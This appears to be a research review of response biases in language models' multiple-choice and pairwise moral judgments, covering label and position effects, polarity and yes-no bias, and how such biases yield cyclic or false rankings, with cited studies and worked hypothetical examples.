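Researchers who study multiple-choice exams disagree about whether an option's label or its position matters more. They often call the label effect "token bias" because the model answers with a label token such as "A".

The main evidence that labels themselves bias models' choices comes from Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They measured how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 percentage points. It was 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B or D might come first, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen answer. They concluded that models favour particular label tokens and that position matters less.

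However, removing the letters also changes the task, because the model writes out an answer instead of naming a letter. The result also varied among the 20 models. Llama 30B still had a pronounced position bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the overall bias grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the label and position effects had been counteracting each other in those two models.

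*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, collects several other findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 43 models favoured "A" even when the options came in random order. Rupprecht and colleagues reported a recency bias, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options lowered performance by 13 to 75 per cent. Didenko and colleagues accept that token bias predominates but say its direction is disputed. These findings do little to settle that dispute, because reordering the options does not separate the effect of the label from that of position if "A" always stays at the top.

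*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) challenges the token explanation with newer models. The models guessed answers to a Ukrainian legal exam from the four options alone, without seeing the questions. If the label tokens cause a preference, changing them should shift it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first slot 9.2 per cent of the time with Latin letters, 9.8 per cent with Cyrillic letters and 9.0 per cent with digits. Its rate for the last slot ranged more widely, from 31 per cent with digits to 48 per cent with Cyrillic letters. The paper describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second".

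That evidence also has a gap, because the labels always appeared in their usual order. A model that avoids the first label in a sequence, whether "A" or "1", would produce the same figures for the first slot. Ruling this out would require shuffling the labels.

Whether labels or order have more effect may well depend on the model and the task. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, tested the two separately in Llama 2 7B. In college mathematics, labels changed 58 per cent of its answers and order changed 46 per cent. In conceptual physics, the figures were 50 and 80 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that when models write exam questions themselves, removing the letters makes them more likely to put the right answer first. This resembles what Brucks and Toubia saw with symbols.

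The dispute makes little difference to a researcher who swaps the contents and averages the log-odds, since the average removes p + m regardless of the size of each term. It does matter to someone who hopes to avoid the bias by choosing neutral labels, because neutral labels can work only if the label is the cause.

### A general lean and unstable answers

As with position effects, an even split between "1" and "2" over a whole list of wrongs can hide many unstable verdicts.

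Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how to separate a model's general lean towards one label from its instability under reordering. The flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen option changes when the researcher reorders the options. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the labels. If every option appears equally often in every slot, the model's overall lean is exactly the flip rate times the skew.

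If a model choosing between two options picks the same wrong in both orders, it answers "1" once and "2" once, so that pair adds nothing to the lean toward either label. If its choice flips, it gives the same label twice. The table shows three invented models, each given 100 pairs in both orders.

| Model | Pairs that flip | Always "1" | Always "2" | Share of "1" among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
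| Few flips, strong skew | 20 | 18 | 2 | 58% |
| Many flips, mild skew | 80 | 48 | 32 | 58% |
| Many flips, no skew | 80 | 40 | 40 | 50% |

In the top row, "1" makes up 90 per cent of the answers to pairs that flip, a skew of 40 points from an even split. Multiplying this skew by the flip rate of 0.2 gives the overall lean of 8 points. The middle row has the same lean, with a flip rate of 0.8 and a skew of 10 points. The model in the bottom row has no lean, but four out of five of its verdicts depend on the presentation.

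In log-odds, a pair flips when p + m is larger than c in absolute value. The skew is large when p + m has the same sign in most of the pairs that flip, because flips with opposite signs cancel in the total.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and found that more accurate models had lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two most likely options had similar probabilities. The skew instead followed the model's estimated preference for particular letters. The study's design doesn't separate letters from slots, so this preference again combines the effects of both.

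They also compared two remedies on questions with at least three options. The first, by Zheng and colleagues, estimates a model's preference for each letter from a small sample of questions and divides that preference out of all the model's answers. It reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. The second combined each question's probabilities in one order with those in the reverse order, and it removed about a third of the flips. A researcher who corrects only for a model's general preference for "1" may therefore balance the labels but still have nearly as many unstable verdicts as before.

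## Polarity effects: which is worse, which is better

Language models sometimes answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of an act and when asked separately whether they oppose it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) documented this yes-no bias in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, describes the bias as stable across repeated answers and far larger than the framing effects found in people.

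A model comparing two wrongs shows a polarity effect if it picks the same one when asked which is worse and again when asked which is better. Most of the evidence on polarity comes from questions about approving or opposing a single act, or from non-moral comparisons, so it bears only indirectly on moral rankings.

### The polarity requirement

If injuring a passer-by is worse than betraying a friend, then betraying a friend is better, so a model should not pick the same option as both worse and better. The probability that it picks an option as worse and the probability that it picks that option as better should therefore add up to 1. In the running example, the model picks the injury as worse with probability 0.73, so it should pick the injury as better with probability 0.27.

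Subtracting 1 from this sum gives a measure of failure. The result is 0 if the two answers mirror each other, 1 if the model always picks the option under both questions, and −1 if it never picks it under either.

If both questions list the options in the same order, a position effect can cause the same failure, because a model that always picks the first option will name it as both worse and better. The researcher therefore has to vary the order as well, which gives four questions for each pair. The table shows the log-odds that the model picks X in each. As before, c is the content difference and p is the position term, which includes any label effect if the labels stay with the slots. The new term, v, is whatever makes the model more likely to pick X under both wordings.

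| Question | X first | X second |
|---|---|---|
| Which is worse? | c + p + v | c − p + v |
| Which is better? | −c + p + v | −c − p + v |

The average of all four log-odds is v. If X always came first, the researcher would get p + v instead and could mistake a first-slot preference for a polarity effect.

The same four questions could show why Yin and colleagues' models tended to pick the second of two poor options when asked for the best one. If the models simply favour the second slot in such pairs, p will be negative in both rows. If they rate the second option as better, p will be positive for "worse" and negative for "better".

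### Questions that are not opposites

A model can fail the polarity requirement without contradicting itself, for example when two wrongs are equally bad and it chooses between them at random. It will then name the same wrong as worse and as better about half the time. The probabilities that it names a given wrong as worse and as better still add up to 1, so it is safer to test the requirement with probabilities than with single answers.

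"Worse" and "better" may also imply different standards. Suppose one man tries to poison a neighbour and fails, while another kills a cyclist through a moment's carelessness. Someone could call the poisoner worse because of his intention, but call his case better because nobody died. "Better" could also mean "more permissible" or "more excusable", especially when neither option is good in the ordinary sense. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the standard in both questions, for example asking which act is more wrong and which is less wrong.

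*MoralBench* (2024), a benchmark that has models pick the more moral of two statements, includes a case in which a man secretly votes against his wife in a local beauty pageant. Some people see this as disloyal, and others see it as a fair personal choice. Asking what is worse may draw attention to the disloyalty, while asking what is better may draw attention to the freedom to choose.

A limited literature search found no study that asks a model both which is worse and which is better about the same pairs of wrongs. Existing studies tend to use one wording each. Wasson and colleagues asked which situation was worse, Chawla and colleagues asked whom to sacrifice, and Jin and colleagues asked whom to save. Comparing their results cannot reveal a polarity effect because the models and cases also differ.

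### Options that win both ways

The psychologist Eldar Shafir reported in *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993) that people sometimes choose and reject the same option. Christian, Kirk and colleagues describe an example in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). One holiday offers beautiful scenery but is expensive and far away, while a trip close to home has few strong points and few drawbacks. People tend to pick the distant holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

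The proposed explanation is that people give more weight to good features when they choose and to bad features when they reject. Suppose that the distant holiday has good features worth g and bad features worth h, and the local trip has neither. The question multiplies the weight of the matching features by 1 + k. The log-odds of picking the distant holiday are then:

- Which do you prefer? (1 + k)g − h
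- Which do you cancel? (1 + k)h − g

If g and h are both 2 and k is 0.5, both expressions equal 1, so people pick the distant holiday 73 per cent of the time under either question. Half the sum of the two expressions is k(g + h)/2, which is the term v from the table above. It grows with the total weight of an option's features, good and bad together, so we can think of v as a salience term that makes an option more likely to be picked under either wording.

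The human evidence for the effect is disputed. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated Shafir's child-custody experiment with several thousand people and did not reproduce his result. The salience model is still useful for describing how a polarity effect could arise in a language model, whether or not it describes people well.

Wrongs can also have strong features on both sides. Stealing medicine for one's sick child is a theft with a powerful excuse, whereas leaving a small debt unpaid is a minor wrong with little to excuse it. A vivid description might have a similar effect. In the running example, betraying a friend is worse than defacing a shrine by 1 unit of log-odds. The next table shows what happens if the shrine case is more striking.

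| Salience term for the shrine | Shrine picked as worse | Shrine picked as better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

With a salience term of 1.5, the model usually picks defacing the shrine, whether the question is which act is worse or which is better. A researcher who asks only which is worse will conclude that defacing the shrine is worse than betraying a friend, and one who asks only which is better will conclude the opposite. If a study uses different wordings for different pairs, these reversals could create a cycle.

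Salience moves with the option, so an experiment that swaps the slots but asks only which option is worse measures c + v. Asking both which is worse and which is better separates the two terms. Half the difference between the log-odds for "worse" and "better" is c, and half their sum is v.

### Best and worst in reward models

Christian and colleagues found a loose parallel in reward models, which developers use to train chat models by scoring each response on how much people are predicted to like it. The researchers used ten open-source reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as a one-word answer to a question. One question asked for the best thing ever and another for the worst.

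Many tokens scored high on one question and low on the other, as expected if "worst" were simply the reverse of "best". But many others scored low on both questions, and a few scored high on both. The last group included non-committal answers such as "depends", refusals such as "impossible", and "sonder", which means the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

The question's wording also changed how steeply scores rose with emotional tone. When the question asked for the best thing, the slope was steeper among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, the slope was steeper among negative words in five of the ten. This resembles the explanation for Shafir's finding, that people give extra weight to features that match the question.

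The parallel has limits. A fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either question, and "depends" is a passable answer to both, so scoring either one similarly on both questions is not a contradiction. The reward models also scored single answers to open questions instead of choosing between two options. Christian and colleagues' results show that the models do not rank answers for "worst" in exactly the reverse of their order for "best", although they could in principle.

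### Reversed comparisons outside ethics

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, tested pairwise comparisons directly, but none were moral. They call the polarity requirement negation invariance. A model compares two items, then answers a question about the reversed relation with the items in the same order. The score is the percentage of ordered pairs where the second answer is the opposite of the first. Random answers would score about 50, and a model that always picked the same slot would score 0.

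The models judged which of two summaries was more coherent, which of two documents was more relevant to a query, and which of two events came first or caused the other. The table shows scores for four of the ten models when they answered without reasoning first.

| Model | Summaries | Documents | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 79.1 | 63.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.1 | 39.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 88.2 | 66.9 |
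| DeepSeek-chat v2 | 84.9 | 89.2 | 91.1 |

These models are old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the results show that a model can be consistent within one wording and inconsistent across two. Phi-3-mini picked the same document under both questions more than half the time, yet 92.5 per cent of the five-document sets that Liu and colleagues sampled from its answers contained no cycle. So a low rate of cycles in answers to "which is worse" is no evidence that "which is better" would produce the matching ranking.

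A low score can come from a preference for one position as well as from a polarity effect, because the items kept their order when the question changed. Having the models reason first did not reliably raise scores. On summaries, Llama 3 8B rose from 48.9 to 61.2, but Llama 2 13B fell from 84.0 to 40.3.

Comparative words can also bias a model towards a matching answer. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models 300 arithmetic comparisons, such as which of two people had spent more time on a task. The models had to answer "more", "less" or "equal". Putting "more" or "less" in the question generally made the models give that word as a wrong answer more often. The larger models were less affected by most wordings, and reasoning before answering reduced the errors.

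This pull should matter less when a model compares two wrongs by answering "1" or "2", since neither answer repeats a word such as "worse". It could matter a great deal if the model has to complete a sentence with "better", "worse" or "equally bad".

### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested negation in 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman who cannot afford surgery for his daughter could easily rob a store. The 16 models had to agree or disagree with either the statement that he should rob the store or the statement that he should not. They collected 30 answers for each wording of each dilemma at a temperature of 0.7, and counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the act.

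By that measure, four small open-weight models endorsed the acts 24 per cent of the time when the statement used "should" and 77 per cent when it used "should not". With the same change in wording, endorsement rose from 25 to 34 per cent in the eight American commercial models and fell from 37 to 21 per cent in the four Chinese ones.

The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the statements in both forms, so their large swing does not mean that they came to favour robbery. On the polarity measure above (agreement with "should" plus agreement with "should not", minus 1), they score −0.54. Elkins and Chun suggest that the models match keywords such as "rob" and fail to process the "not", but a general lean towards answering "disagree" would produce the same figure.

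Elkins and Chun also had people read 198 of the responses, including the explanations that followed the verdicts. Of 102 responses that the agree-or-disagree measure had counted as endorsements, 39 were not, and in 25 of those 39 the explanation opposed the act. Among the small open-weight models, the verdict and the explanation conflicted in about a third of the responses that people read. Elkins and Chun then used the human labels to estimate support across all 16 models. Support fell from 34 per cent with "should" to 26 per cent with "should not", a much smaller change than the swing in the small models had suggested.

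"He should" and "he should not" are contraries, so they cannot both be true but can both be false. Someone who thinks an act is optional can consistently reject both. Elkins and Chun doubt that this affected their results, because the human readers found only one response in 198 that treated the act as permissible but not required. Thinking that two acts are both optional is not a reason to reject both "worse" and "better", because one act is still worse unless they are tied or incomparable.

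### What a yes-or-no answer combines

Huang's study addresses the ambiguity in results like these. When a model answers "no", it may be rejecting the proposal, favouring the word "no", or favouring the place where "no" appears in the prompt. Asking the opposite question changes the answer a consistent model should give, but it cannot separate these three causes.

Huang used 20 established dilemmas on topics such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing wealth and assisted dying. In each, one option aims at the greater good and the other follows a moral rule. The study tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families with different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials, all at temperature 1. The main analysis covers 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about veterinary care.

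The first part of the design varies both the polarity of the question and the printed order of the answers. The model has to say either whether it approves of a course of action or whether it opposes it, and the instructions list either "yes" or "no" first. For each order, Huang calculates a contrast equivalent to the probability of "yes" to "approve" plus the probability of "yes" to "oppose", minus 1. A consistent model scores 0 because it answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

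Two extreme cases show how the crossing works. A model that always answers "no" has a contrast of −1 in both orders. A model that always picks the word printed last has a contrast of −1 when "yes" comes first and +1 when "no" comes first. Half the sum of the two contrasts therefore measures the effect of the answer word, and half their difference measures the effect of position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest contrast in the study, −0.91 with "yes" printed first. It answered "yes" only about 5 per cent of the time, whereas a consistent model would have done so half the time. With "no" printed first, the contrast was about −0.48. Huang's method attributes −0.70 to the answer word and −0.21 to position, so the model leaned strongly towards "no" and more weakly towards whichever word came last. These estimates rest on partial data, because only 43 per cent of the planned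 sets of matched questions had a usable answer in every version.

### Verdict attachment

In a yes-or-no question, "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict. To separate the word from the verdict, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. A prompt might ask whether the model approves of an action and tell it to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Other versions asked whether the model opposed the action, swapped the meanings of the labels, or listed the negative verdict first. Combining these three variations in every possible way gives eight versions of each question.

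Across the eight versions, a model with a fixed moral view should give the affirmative verdict half the time, since it would say yes to one polarity and no to the other. A model that always picks A, or always picks the first option, would also do so half the time. Verdict attachment is a bias towards the affirmative verdict that remains once answer word, label and position are balanced. On Huang's scale, it is 0 for an even split and 1 for a model that always gives the affirmative verdict.

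GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a yes-no contrast of only −0.08, but its verdict attachment was +0.42. It gave the affirmative verdict about 71 per cent of the time. The table compares it with four other configurations. A negative answer-word value means a lean towards "no", and a negative position value means a lean towards the last word printed.

| Configuration | Yes-no contrast | Answer word | Position | Verdict attachment |
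|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Luna answered "yes" to ordinary yes-or-no questions slightly less than half the time, which is puzzling because a general pull towards affirmative verdicts should have made "yes" more common than "no". A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled the pull, or the pull may appear mainly when a label stands in for the verdict. One of Huang's further tests favours the second explanation. When "I do" and "I do not" served as labels with interchangeable meanings, Luna leaned towards "I do" by +0.29, so it showed no general bias against affirmative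 words.

The attachment persisted when Huang replaced A and B with other pairs of labels, such as 1 and 2 or plus and minus signs. But in a follow-up, Huang stopped switching between "approve" and "oppose" and asked a separate question about each of the two courses of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a lean towards "no" of −0.29 appeared. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's response to one way of reversing a question and may not apply to others.

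When a model compares two wrongs, the answer format affects which biases can arise. If the model must answer "1" or "2" to say which wrong is worse, a bias towards "yes" or "no" can't affect its choice, though position, label and salience still can. If a researcher instead asks "Is injuring a passer-by worse than betraying a friend?", that bias can affect the answer. A model with a strong lean towards "no" could deny that the injury is worse and, if asked, also deny that it is better.

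### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning reduced the largest biases in Huang's study. Sonnet 4.5's contrast shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 when it had a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, and Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42. But in Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning left the lean towards "no" about as strong as before, although it reduced the effect of position from −0.13 to −0.02.

The overall contrast can hide the effect of reasoning. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22 across the three reasoning settings, while its overall contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. More reasoning was not always better. GPT-5.4-mini's contrast rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

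Asking a model to reason also does not guarantee that it will. At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99 per cent of its calls, and Luna used none on about 60 per cent. Researchers who compare "reasoning" with "no reasoning" need to check how much the model reasoned, because the two conditions may be nearly identical.

### Why the bias is largest near a tie

The biases were concentrated in dilemmas where the model had no strong view. Huang measured each model's view separately, using ratings of how acceptable each course was, and then fitted a simple curve to its yes-or-no answers. Let t be the strength of the model's view in favour of one course, f the shift caused by the form of the question, and w how gradually the model's answers change as its view changes. The log-odds that it endorses the course are:

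- In the form that favours the course: (t + f)/w
- In the form that works against it: (t − f)/w

If f and w are both 0.2 and the model has no view (t = 0), it endorses the course 73 per cent of the time in one form and 27 per cent in the other. If t is instead 0.8, the figures are 99 and 95 per cent. The underlying shift is the same size in both cases but, as with position effects, it matters mainly when the choice is close.

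A small average bias can have several causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a contrast close to zero even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near ties for it, which is fairly good evidence that the wording had little effect. Gemini 3 Flash also had a contrast close to zero, but only three dilemmas were near ties for it, and the fitted curve suggests that the answer word and position pulled it strongly in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that its answers switched abruptly from one course to the other, so they give little information about how much the wording could sway it.

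Huang tested the curve on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5. The curve predicted an average word effect of −0.44, and the observed average was −0.49. Its predictions for individual dilemmas had a correlation of only 0.20 with the observed effects. The curve can indicate how much bias to expect across a set of questions, but it does not reliably predict which verdicts will change.

A test for polarity effects in comparisons of wrongs needs pairs that are nearly tied, as a test for position effects does, but it has to present each pair in both wordings ("which is worse" and "which is better") as well as in both orders.

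## How these effects produce cycles or false rankings

Position, label and polarity effects act on one pair at a time. A cycle appears only when no single ranking is consistent with all three verdicts in a triad, so the same bias can produce a cycle, a false ranking or no error. Every example below that uses wrongness scores is hypothetical.

### A bonus for the first slot

In the running example, injuring a passer-by (A) has a wrongness of 3, betraying a friend (B) has 2 and defacing a shrine (C) has 1. Suppose a model answers without randomness. It adds a fixed bonus, the position term p, to the wrongness of whichever option comes first, then picks the option with the higher total as worse. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) similarly models position bias as a constant shift in the difference between two scores.

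The researcher prints the pairs as (B, A), (C, B) and (C, A), so the less serious wrong always comes first and gets the bonus. The table shows both totals and the model's pick for each comparison.

| Bonus | (B, A) | (C, B) | (C, A) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 v 3: A | 1.5 v 2: B | 1.5 v 3: A | A, B, C (true ranking) |
| 1.5 | 3.5 v 3: B | 2.5 v 2: C | 2.5 v 3: A | Cycle |
| 2.5 | 4.5 v 3: B | 3.5 v 2: C | 3.5 v 3: C | C, B, A (exact reverse) |

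A bonus of 0.5 is smaller than every difference in wrongness, so it changes none of the model's choices. A bonus of 1.5 outweighs the two differences of 1 but not the difference of 2. The model then picks B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is a cycle. A bonus of 2.5 outweighs all three differences, so the model ranks the wrongs in reverse order.

Any bonus between 1 and 2 gives the cycle, and any bonus above 2 gives the reversed ranking. If a newer model's position bias grows enough to push the bonus above 2, the cycle disappears, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has become more coherent.

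A label effect can produce the same table, because the usual prompt labels the first option "1" and a bonus for that label is also a bonus for the first option.

### The role of the layout

The layout is the rule that decides which member of each pair comes first. In the next table, the bonus stays at 2.5 and only the layout changes.

| Layout | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
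| (A, B), (B, C), (A, C) | 5.5 v 2: A | 4.5 v 1: B | 5.5 v 1: A | A, B, C (true ranking) |
| (A, B), (B, C), (C, A) | 5.5 v 2: A | 4.5 v 1: B | 3.5 v 3: C | Cycle |

In the top row, the more serious wrong always comes first, so the bonus only widens its lead, and the model gives the true ranking at any positive bonus. The bottom row reverses only the order of the last pair, which creates a cycle once the bonus exceeds 2.

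The ranking A, B, C becomes a cycle only if both close verdicts reverse and the wide one does not, or if the wide verdict alone reverses. A bonus of 1.5 caused the first pattern when the pairs were printed as (B, A), (C, B) and (C, A). A bonus of 2.5 caused the second with the rotating layout in the bottom row above. Any other combination of reversed verdicts gives a false ranking.

If the model favours the second slot instead, the results for the two layouts swap. Printing the less serious wrong first gives the true ranking however strong the bias is, while printing the more serious wrong first gives a cycle at first and a reversed ranking as the bias grows.

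The favoured slot can change for reasons unrelated to the options. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two summaries of a news article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was in the first slot, in both orders, for 52 per cent of pairs, and whichever was in the second slot for 1 per cent. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7 and 26 per cent. In the running example, a similar switch from a first-slot bonus of 1.5 to a second-slot bonus of 1.5 would turn the cycle into the true ranking, even if the order within each pair stayed the same.

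A rotating layout looks fair, because each wrong comes first exactly once. With more options, this kind of fairness can produce as many cycles as possible. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give a standard formula for counting cyclic triads. If option i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, then:

number of cyclic triads = number of triads − sum of sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 over all options

The formula works because every triad that forms a ranking has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option with sᵢ wins is the top option in sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of options it beats.

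If a model always picks the first slot, an option's wins are simply the number of times it comes first. The researcher can therefore work out the number of cycles from the layout alone. Take seven wrongs, which form 35 triads:

- **List order:** each wrong comes before all those below it on the researcher's list. The wrongs come first 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, so the formula gives 35 − 35 = 0 cycles.
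- **Equal turns:** each wrong comes first in three of its six pairs. The formula gives 35 − 7 × 3 = 14 cycles, the most that seven options allow.

Giving every wrong the same number of turns in the first slot is therefore no substitute for asking about each pair in both orders.

*EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark in which models judge how well responses fit a set of values, measures cycles by showing pairs in rotation (A then B, B then C, C then A), so a judge that picks the same slot three times in a row counts as having a cycle. In a test of this measure with five models as judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest cycle rate, 5 per cent, and GPT-4.1 Nano the highest, 15 per cent, when the judges gave verdicts without first writing a separate reflection on each response. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the same slot in both orders for 21 per cent of pairs, and GPT-4.1 Nano did so for 45 per cent. The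 other three judges fell in between on both measures, and judges with more order bias had higher cycle rates. Five judges are a small sample, and their cycle rates might well have been lower if the pairs had been in list order, with A before C.

### Biased answers without cycles

A low cycle count does not show that position effects are absent, because a strong position bias can produce a perfectly consistent ranking. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models compare the possible answers to exam questions two at a time, and checked transitivity separately for pairs in list order and in reverse list order. The models scored between 89 and 97 per cent on transitivity, against 59 per cent for random answers, but only 67 to 83 per cent of the pairs had the same winner in both orders.

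Moral comparisons can show the same pattern in a more extreme form. Wasson and colleagues used wrongs that each violate one of seven moral principles, sorted into six sets by severity. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked a man lashing his pony as the worst of the seven and a coach celebrating with the team that had just beaten his own as the least bad. When the researchers swapped the order within every pair, the coach became the worst and the man with the pony the least bad. Neither order produced a cycle, but comparing the two published rankings shows that 20 of the 21 pairwise verdicts reversed. Llama 4 Maverick on the same set and Grok 4.1 Fast on another each also reversed 20 of 21 verdicts without a cycle in either order.

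A constant bonus for one slot cannot fully explain these reversals. If Gemini and Llama saw that set's pairs in the same original order, they favoured the same slot when the pony was paired with the coach, but opposite slots when it was paired with the sanctity violation. At least one model therefore favoured different slots in the two pairs. Whatever the cause, a researcher who used only one of the orders would have found a perfectly consistent ranking and had no reason to doubt it.

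Pokharel and colleagues point out that counting cycles cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. They also describe a method that shuffles the options and decides every comparison by the shuffled order. It never produces a cycle, but its ranking is arbitrary and changes with each run.

Their own experiments used three small open-weight models to rank people for housing support and emergency care. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the most cycles on three of them, but its rankings agreed best from one run to the next. A model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other, and neither measure shows whether a ranking is right.

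### Random order

Many researchers randomise the order of each pair, which stops the layout from favouring a particular wrong on average. But if each pair comes up only once, the layout still favours one of the two wrongs in that comparison.

When the bonus for being listed first exceeds every difference in wrongness, the model always picks the first option. If the order is random, each option in a pair is then equally likely to be picked. Two of the eight possible sets of verdicts on a triad are cyclic, so the probability of a cycle is 1/4. A model that answered at random would produce cycles at the same rate, even though this model follows a strict rule.

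If every choice between two of the seven wrongs were a coin flip, the expected number of cycles among the 35 triads would be 35 × 1/4 = 8.75. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives a more general formula, which multiplies twice the number of triads by the average probability that three choices form a cycle in a given direction. For coin flips that probability is 1/8, so the result is again 8.75. The triads overlap, but this does not affect the expected number. The actual number varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2.6.

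Researchers often report Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. Seven options allow at most 14 cyclic triads. If the order within each pair is random, a model that always picks the option shown first would produce 8.75 cyclic triads on average, for an average score of about 0.38 (1 − 8.75/14). The same model would score 1 if every pair followed the list order and 0 if each option came first in the same number of pairs.

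A smaller bonus has a different effect. The table gives the probability of each outcome for the original three wrongs when the order of each pair is random.

| Bonus | True ranking | Cycle | False ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |

With a bonus of 1.5, the model always judges the wide comparison correctly and judges each close one incorrectly half the time. If both close verdicts are incorrect, the result is a cycle. If only one is incorrect, two neighbouring wrongs swap places, producing a false ranking. False rankings are at least twice as common as cycles in this example, so counting only cycles misses most of the faulty results.

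A longer list contains wider differences, so a moderate bonus cannot produce cycles in most of its triads. Suppose that seven wrongs are each 1 unit apart and the bonus is again 1.5. The bonus can reverse only neighbours, so only the five triads of consecutive wrongs can form cycles. Each does so a quarter of the time, which gives an expected 1.25 cycles, compared with 8.75 if all 35 triads formed cycles at that rate. A triad reaches that rate once the bonus exceeds each of the two smaller differences within it. For every triad on the list to reach it, the bonus would have to exceed 5, because the top wrong, the bottom wrong and a neighbour of either have differences of 1, 5 and 6.

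A reported rate near one in four is not enough to identify this mechanism. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently models judge other models' responses. They classed between 21 and 23 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's triads as non-transitive, but this count included patterns with ties, such as A beating B while C ties with both. When they dropped the rule that treated near-even scores as ties, the rate fell to between 0.25 and 2 per cent. They also averaged the two orders before classifying the triads, so neither rate describes answers from a single random order.

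### Mixing "worse" and "better"

Polarity can create a cycle even without position effects. Suppose the shrine case is described so strikingly that it has a salience of 5, which makes the model more likely to pick it under either wording of the question. The other two wrongs have a salience of 0. An option's score is its wrongness plus its salience when the question is which act is worse, and its salience minus its wrongness when the question is which act is better.

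| Wrong | Score for "worse" | Score for "better" |
|---|---|---|
| A, injuring a passer-by | 3 | −3 |
| B, betraying a friend | 2 | −2 |
| C, defacing a shrine | 6 | 4 |

The model picks the option with the higher score. The next table shows all six comparisons.

| Pair | "Which is worse?" | "Which is better?" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 v 2: A is worse | −3 v −2: B is better, so A is worse |
| B and C | 2 v 6: C is worse | −2 v 4: C is better, so B is worse |
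| C and A | 6 v 3: C is worse | 4 v −3: C is better, so A is worse |

A researcher who always asks "which is worse" gets the ranking C, A, B. One who always asks "which is better" gets the true ranking, A, B, C, but only because the striking description belongs to the least serious wrong. If the passer-by case had the salience of 5 instead, the model would always pick it as better, and the ranking would be B, C, A.

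Each wording gives a ranking when used alone, but a mixture of wordings may not. Suppose the researcher asks "which is worse" about A and B and about C and A, but "which is better" about B and C. The model's answers imply that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Changing the order of the options would not remove this cycle, because the model has no position effect. The same mixture produces a cycle whenever the salience of the shrine case is above 2.

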